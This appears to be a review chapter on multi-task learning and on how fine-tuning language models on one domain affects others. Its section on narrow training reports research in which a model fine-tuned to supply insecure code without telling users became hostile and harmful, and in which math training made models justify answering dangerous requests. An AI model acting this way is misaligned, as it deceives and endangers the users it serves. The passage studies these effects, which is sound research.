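One way round the limit is to choose at random between two trained models. In the example above, using each specialised model half the time gives an expected loss of 5 on each task, which is lower than the balanced model's 6. But each answer comes from a model that is good at only one of the tasks.

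The theorems cover only training loss in very narrow linear networks. Once the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest training loss at the same time, so there is no trade-off. This may be why Xin and colleagues found no gap in practice, although Hu and colleagues say there is still no theory of weighted sums in modern networks.

### Does gradient conflict explain errors on new examples?

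Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, tested whether the effect of joint training on the training loss explains its effect on accuracy. They split a set of clothing images in half and treated each half as a task. Training on both halves helped the first task, but hurt it when they shuffled the labels of the second half.

They then compared joint and separate training at points where the first task's training loss was equal. Test accuracy already differed when that loss was more than 1,000 times its final value, and the difference lasted for the rest of training. Experiments on four other collections gave similar results, so the harm didn't come from joint training failing to fit the training data well.

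Mueller and colleagues also checked three properties of training that researchers have used to explain accuracy on new data, but none of them separated helpful joint training from harmful joint training. One is sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise after a small change in the parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided into 20 tasks, joint training increased sharpness both for fruits and vegetables, where test accuracy fell by 8.8 points, and for large herbivores, where accuracy rose by 3.9 points.

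Finally, they trained three of the CIFAR-100 tasks alongside many different sets of other tasks. Greater conflict between a task's gradient and the total gradient correlated with greater sharpness, but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. Fish classification did best with the set of tasks that conflicted with it most. This is good evidence that reducing conflict doesn't reliably improve accuracy, though it comes from only three tasks in one dataset.

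Gama and Grassi found a clearer pattern when they compared whole problems. The average similarity between a task's gradient and the average direction was about 0.7 where equal weights matched the optimisers, 0.45 on the harder Cityscapes versions and 0.3 on the molecules. But these problems also differ in the number of tasks and the kinds of loss, so the pattern doesn't show that conflict caused the difference.

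The correlation on CIFAR-100 may be weak because each task has its own photographs. Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* that gradient similarity reveals how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. They define the overlap between two tasks as the number of examples labelled for both divided by the number labelled for at least one.

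Zhang and Cheng studied 1,427 drugs, each labelled for all 27 types of side effect. The similarity of two tasks' gradients closely followed the correlation between their labels ($r = 0.94$). They then removed labels to reduce the overlap, so that fewer drugs had labels for both tasks. $r$ stayed over 0.65 when the overlap was above 40%, but was under 0.25 and indistinguishable from noise when it was below 30%. They also report that gradient similarity predicted the gain from joint training ($r = 0.71$).

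The 30% threshold comes from molecular data and may not apply elsewhere. A set of 21 protein targets with an average overlap of about 20% still gave $r = 0.67$, which Zhang and Cheng attribute to pairs with higher overlap. Their claim that separate examples carry no information is also too strong as a general rule, because two large random halves of one dataset share no examples but produce nearly the same gradient for the same task. When tasks share examples, a developer can calculate the correlation between the tasks' labels without training a network.

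### Separate parts for each task

Instead of managing conflict in shared parameters, a developer can give each task some parameters of its own. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this cheaply. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices for each task $t$:

$$W_t = W + B_tA_t$$

If $W$ is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 numbers. Each task adds only 12,288 more if $B_t$ is 768 by 8 and $A_t$ is 8 by 768.

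Keeping these parts separate has a cost in use. Each task's version of the encoder produces a different representation, so getting four answers about one photograph requires four passes through the encoder. CRLoMTL avoids this by merging the parts. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. It trains each task's matrices on that task alone.
2. It finds a few directions that the tasks' $A_t$ matrices have in common, keeps the part of each task's update along those directions, and averages the results.
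3. It runs the network with this merged update and uses the total loss to adjust every task's matrices.

After training, the software adds the merged update to $W$, so the finished network is as fast as an ordinary joint one.

| Method on PASCAL-Context | Parameters trained | Average change from separate networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate networks | 112.6 million | 0 |
| Ordinary joint training | 29.5 million | +2.23% |
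| One low-rank part shared by all tasks | – | −0.60% |
| Separate low-rank parts, merged by averaging | – | +2.50% |
| CRLoMTL | 4.4 million | +2.77% |

The last three rows suggest that separate parts account for most of the gain over a shared low-rank part, and that the special merging rule adds little. Training is slower because four tasks need five passes per batch, and it slows further as tasks are added. For CelebA's 40 attributes, Agiza and colleagues used seven shared groups of low-rank parts and gained 3.50%. Giving every attribute its own part raised the gain to 4.31% but required many more passes.

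Merging also makes the tasks share an encoder again, and performance falls on one task even though it improves on average. In outlining parts of the human body, the separate network scored 61.9 and CRLoMTL scored 60.4, and no other joint method matched the separate network. A developer who needs the best result on that task would still have to train a separate network for it, with about 28 million parameters.

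## Transfer between tasks in language models

Hospital A's pneumonia classifier has no output for a collapsed lung, so researchers can't measure whether further pneumonia training makes it better or worse at detecting one. But a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in any text, so a single pretrained model can attempt a physics problem, a program and a request for a polite email. Researchers can train it further on one task and see how its scores on the others change. A lower score on another task is a sign of forgetting, the loss of an ability the model had before. Researchers measure forgetting against the same model before the extra training, whereas they measure negative transfer against a model that never learned the other task.

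### Two ways to continue training

In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, the model learns to reproduce worked answers, which often come from a stronger model. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Reinforcement learning, or RL, needs no worked answers if a program can check the result. The model writes several answers to each question, the program gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and training makes the successful answers more likely. GRPO, the version in most of the studies below, weights each answer by its advantage:

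$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model can't learn from comparing them. RL therefore depends on the model already producing right answers occasionally, while SFT can train it on answers it would almost never write.

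### What mathematics training does elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, only on mathematics questions. They used correct worked answers from the larger Qwen3-32B for SFT and only the final answers for RL. Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Before | After SFT | After RL |
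|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and other non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints the average of the four scores as 60.0, but it is 51.0.) Among more than 20 released models, those trained with reinforcement learning also kept or improved their other abilities more consistently than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

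Some of these changes probably reflect how the models answered rather than what they could do. Nearly all of SFT's gain in the second row came from ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. A later study measured the same model before SFT at 54.3 on ACPBench, so Huan and colleagues' test seems to have missed much of the model's planning ability. On HaluEval, which asks whether a given answer contains made-up information, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 after SFT. Guessing "yes" or "no" should be right about half the time, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. This failure still affects users, but it is easier to repair than lost knowledge.

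### The same training in two models

That later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
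| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

These results don't show that Qwen and Gemma models differ in general, because the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, while the Qwen model came straight from pretraining and had more to gain from any practice at answering questions. But they do show that, even with RL, a gain in mathematics doesn't reliably predict how performance on other tasks will change. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its score on programming contests from 23.6 to 30.2, but its tool-use score was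 still about ten points below its starting level.

### Which domains help which

Yang, Wang and colleagues (*When Domains Interact*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time. The table shows the percentage points gained on each test.

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
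| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on any of the four domains raised the mathematics score by about 20 points. On the logic test, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, the model scored 97.7% after training on such problems, but no more than 33% after training on any other domain. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included a lot of mathematics and little logic of this kind.

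The science questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the model scored only about 10% before mathematics training and 19.6% after it. Much of that gain could come from practice at giving a readable answer, and so could some of the gain in mathematics.

The order of training also mattered. In a separate set of experiments, a model trained only on mathematics scored 82.8% in mathematics, and one trained only on science scored 38.3% in science. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, so the later mathematics training had lowered the science score by about 13 points.

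With three domains, the gap between the best and worst orders was larger:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

Mixing the domains gave the highest average score and avoided the need to find the right order. It also removed a conflict between logic and science that had lowered the logic score regardless of which came first.

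### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Many researchers summarise the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) with the title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of its tests, a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to reach a target. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), SFT lowered performance by 8–80% across four such changes of task, while RL raised it by 3–61%. The RL models first went through a round of SFT, because without it their output format was too unstable for RL to work. The 2025 study therefore compared additional SFT with RL after that first round.

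The usual explanation is that RL leaves the model closer to where it started. RL reinforces answers that the model wrote itself, whereas SFT trains it on answers from another source. Huan and colleagues found that the token probabilities of their RL model stayed much closer to the original's than those of their SFT model, on mathematics and on other tasks. The change in behaviour, rather than the number of parameters changed, seems to matter, since *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods change a similar proportion of parameters.

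Cheng and colleagues turn this into a simple theory, in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose the original model uses algebra for 50% of problems, exhaustive search for 30% and a diagram for 20%. On the training problems, algebra and search both work and diagrams don't, and every worked answer for SFT happens to use search. If the new task's questions resemble the training questions closely enough for these preferences to carry over, the theory predicts the following after long training:

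| Strategy | Original model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra | 50% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Search | 30% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Diagram | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a model can solve problems with algebra, a diagram or search, and diagrams fail on the training task. In theory, reinforcement learning (RL) removes the diagram strategy and keeps the original ratio between algebra and search, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked answers that use search keeps only search. On a new task that needs algebra, RL therefore helps and SFT does harm. On one that needs a diagram, both cause forgetting, and on one that needs search, SFT does best. The theory assumes that the model has only the worked answers to go on during SFT, which is harsher than real SFT, but it is consistent with one measured result. SFT on worked answers from a Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks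 outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of them.

If transfer depends on how close the training text is to what the model might have written, methods other than RL should also transfer well when they train on such text. Two studies support this. In one, *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the answers and a teacher model scores each token. When teacher and student came from the same base model, training on mathematics questions brought the student's coding close to the teacher's level. A stronger teacher from a different base model produced a weaker student. Students also picked up their teachers' weaknesses. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and the student's science score fell even when the training questions were about science.

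The other study, *ROSS* (2026), took a model that had been through RL on mathematics and fine-tuned it on answers it had written earlier in that training, after a second model had picked out the useful passages. Its coding average rose from 41.2 to 44.2 and its instruction-following score from 33.3 to 34.6. In a related experiment without that selection, fine-tuning on all the successful answers lowered instruction following from 44.6 to 41.5, so training on a model's own answers doesn't by itself prevent losses on other tasks.

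### When supervised fine-tuning transfers too

Some apparent failures of SFT come from stopping training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long worked answers in mathematics. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of better mathematics scores and little or no gain elsewhere. After eight passes, the code score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Several scores fell below the original model's before recovering.

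Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. The content of the answers also mattered. Lower-quality mathematics solutions cut the code score to 20.4%, while long worked answers to a toy arithmetic game raised the AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Ren and colleagues think that habits such as checking a step and backing out of a dead end are what transfers. Smaller models tended to copy the length of the answers without the benefit.

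Another reason SFT can transfer less well than RL is that it often gets less data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 general reasoning tasks. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per question did worse. But RL had used eight answers per question. When SFT had as many, about 138,000 in total, it did about as well as RL, even though some 98,000 of those answers were wrong. SFT on the best mixture, with 90% of the answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one, beat RL. This method still requires running RL first, but it shows that SFT can pass on whatever made the RL model better at other tasks.

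"SFT memorises" is therefore a fair description of one common recipe, a short training run on one answer per question from a different model, but not of SFT in general. Developers also rarely have to choose between SFT and RL. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which bugs in the training software explained some of the reported advantages of more elaborate combinations of the two. With the bugs fixed, plain SFT followed by RL did best.

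### New skills and old ones

Logic puzzles contain little algebra, so when training on them raises a mathematics score by 24 points, the model must have learned most of the mathematics in pretraining. One way to check for such existing ability is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning (RL) raised Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5% with one attempt per problem. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 90.0% of the problems and the RL model 83.3%, which suggests that RL had mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. However, the difference is only two problems out of 30, and on AIME 2025 the RL model solved two more than the original. On BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

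A more direct test is to take pretraining away. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, fine-tuned models on about 100 billion tokens of worked answers in either mathematics or programming. Some models had full pretraining on 18 trillion tokens, some had 10 billion tokens, and some started from random parameters. These are the results for the largest size, 14 billion parameters:

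| Pretraining | Fine-tuned? | School mathematics (MATH-500) | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | No | 56.5% | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| None | Yes | 79.2% | 29.0% | 51.0% |
| 10 billion tokens | Yes | 88.0% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Full | Yes | 92.5% | 44.8% | 60.3% |

So a model can learn these skills from fine-tuning data alone if there is enough of it. "No pretraining" is slightly overstated, because pretrained models wrote the worked answers and 100 billion tokens is a lot of text. But the result rules out the idea that fine-tuning can only bring out skills learned in pretraining. The two kinds of evidence involve very different amounts of training. A rise in accuracy after training on 5,000 problems from another domain suggests that the model already had the skill, though it can learn a new skill from 100 billion tokens.

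In Hassid and colleagues' experiments, skills learned in programming or mathematics did not carry over to the other subject. Models trained on programming scored 0.1% or less in mathematics, and models trained on mathematics scored at most 0.4% in programming, with or without pretraining. Failure to transfer can't fully explain the pretrained models' low mathematics scores, because the original 14-billion-parameter model had scored 56.5% on MATH-500 under lenient marking. Either training on programming had erased that ability or the model no longer put its answers in the box that the marking software looked for, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

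### When narrow training spreads too far

Fine-tuning on one task can also cause unwanted behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the users said they wanted insecure code for a class on security. The model trained on these examples didn't give the harmful answers. The behaviour apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

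The best-supported explanation comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and a model needs some internal representation of them to predict what they would write. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters that grew stronger after this kind of fine-tuning. Strengthening it artificially in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. On this account, training on insecure code mostly made the model more likely to act like a character it had already learned. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour, which would be surprising if the insecure code had changed the model extensively. It is less clear why the training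 shifts the model's whole character instead of teaching it only to write insecure code, though one general shift may be easier to learn.

Training on harmless data can have a milder version of this effect. Ren and colleagues' models became more likely to answer dangerous requests after training on mathematics, and wrote justifications such as "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training data contained the same mathematics answers without the long reasoning. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen's score for handling harmful requests correctly fell from 74.0 to 66.3 after reinforcement learning and to 24.5 after supervised fine-tuning. The last figure may be too low, because the tests cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to reason at length.

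### Consistency on easy questions

A model's accuracy can also fall when the questions in a task change only slightly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) changed the surface form of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models. In law and ethics, it fell by 19.8 points.

The strongest models of late 2026 are more consistent, but not completely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions in a family differ by small edits, like a renamed object, a reordered clause or a changed picture. These edits can change the right answer, so they are slightly more than rewording. The last column estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family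 correctly four times each.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of this drop is expected because answering several questions correctly is always less likely than answering one. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four attempts, so its answers rarely varied. If its failures on different versions were unrelated, it would answer all four versions in a family correctly $0.975^4 \approx 90\%$ of the time, close to the 92.4% that Kelly and colleagues measured. Results for the other leading models were similar. A model's failure on one version does little to predict whether it will fail the next, which is hard to explain if the model simply lacks the skill. However,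 different models often failed the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong, and almost none had trouble with the other three.

These error rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the edited versions. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle even though its key condition was different, or accepted a false premise in the question.
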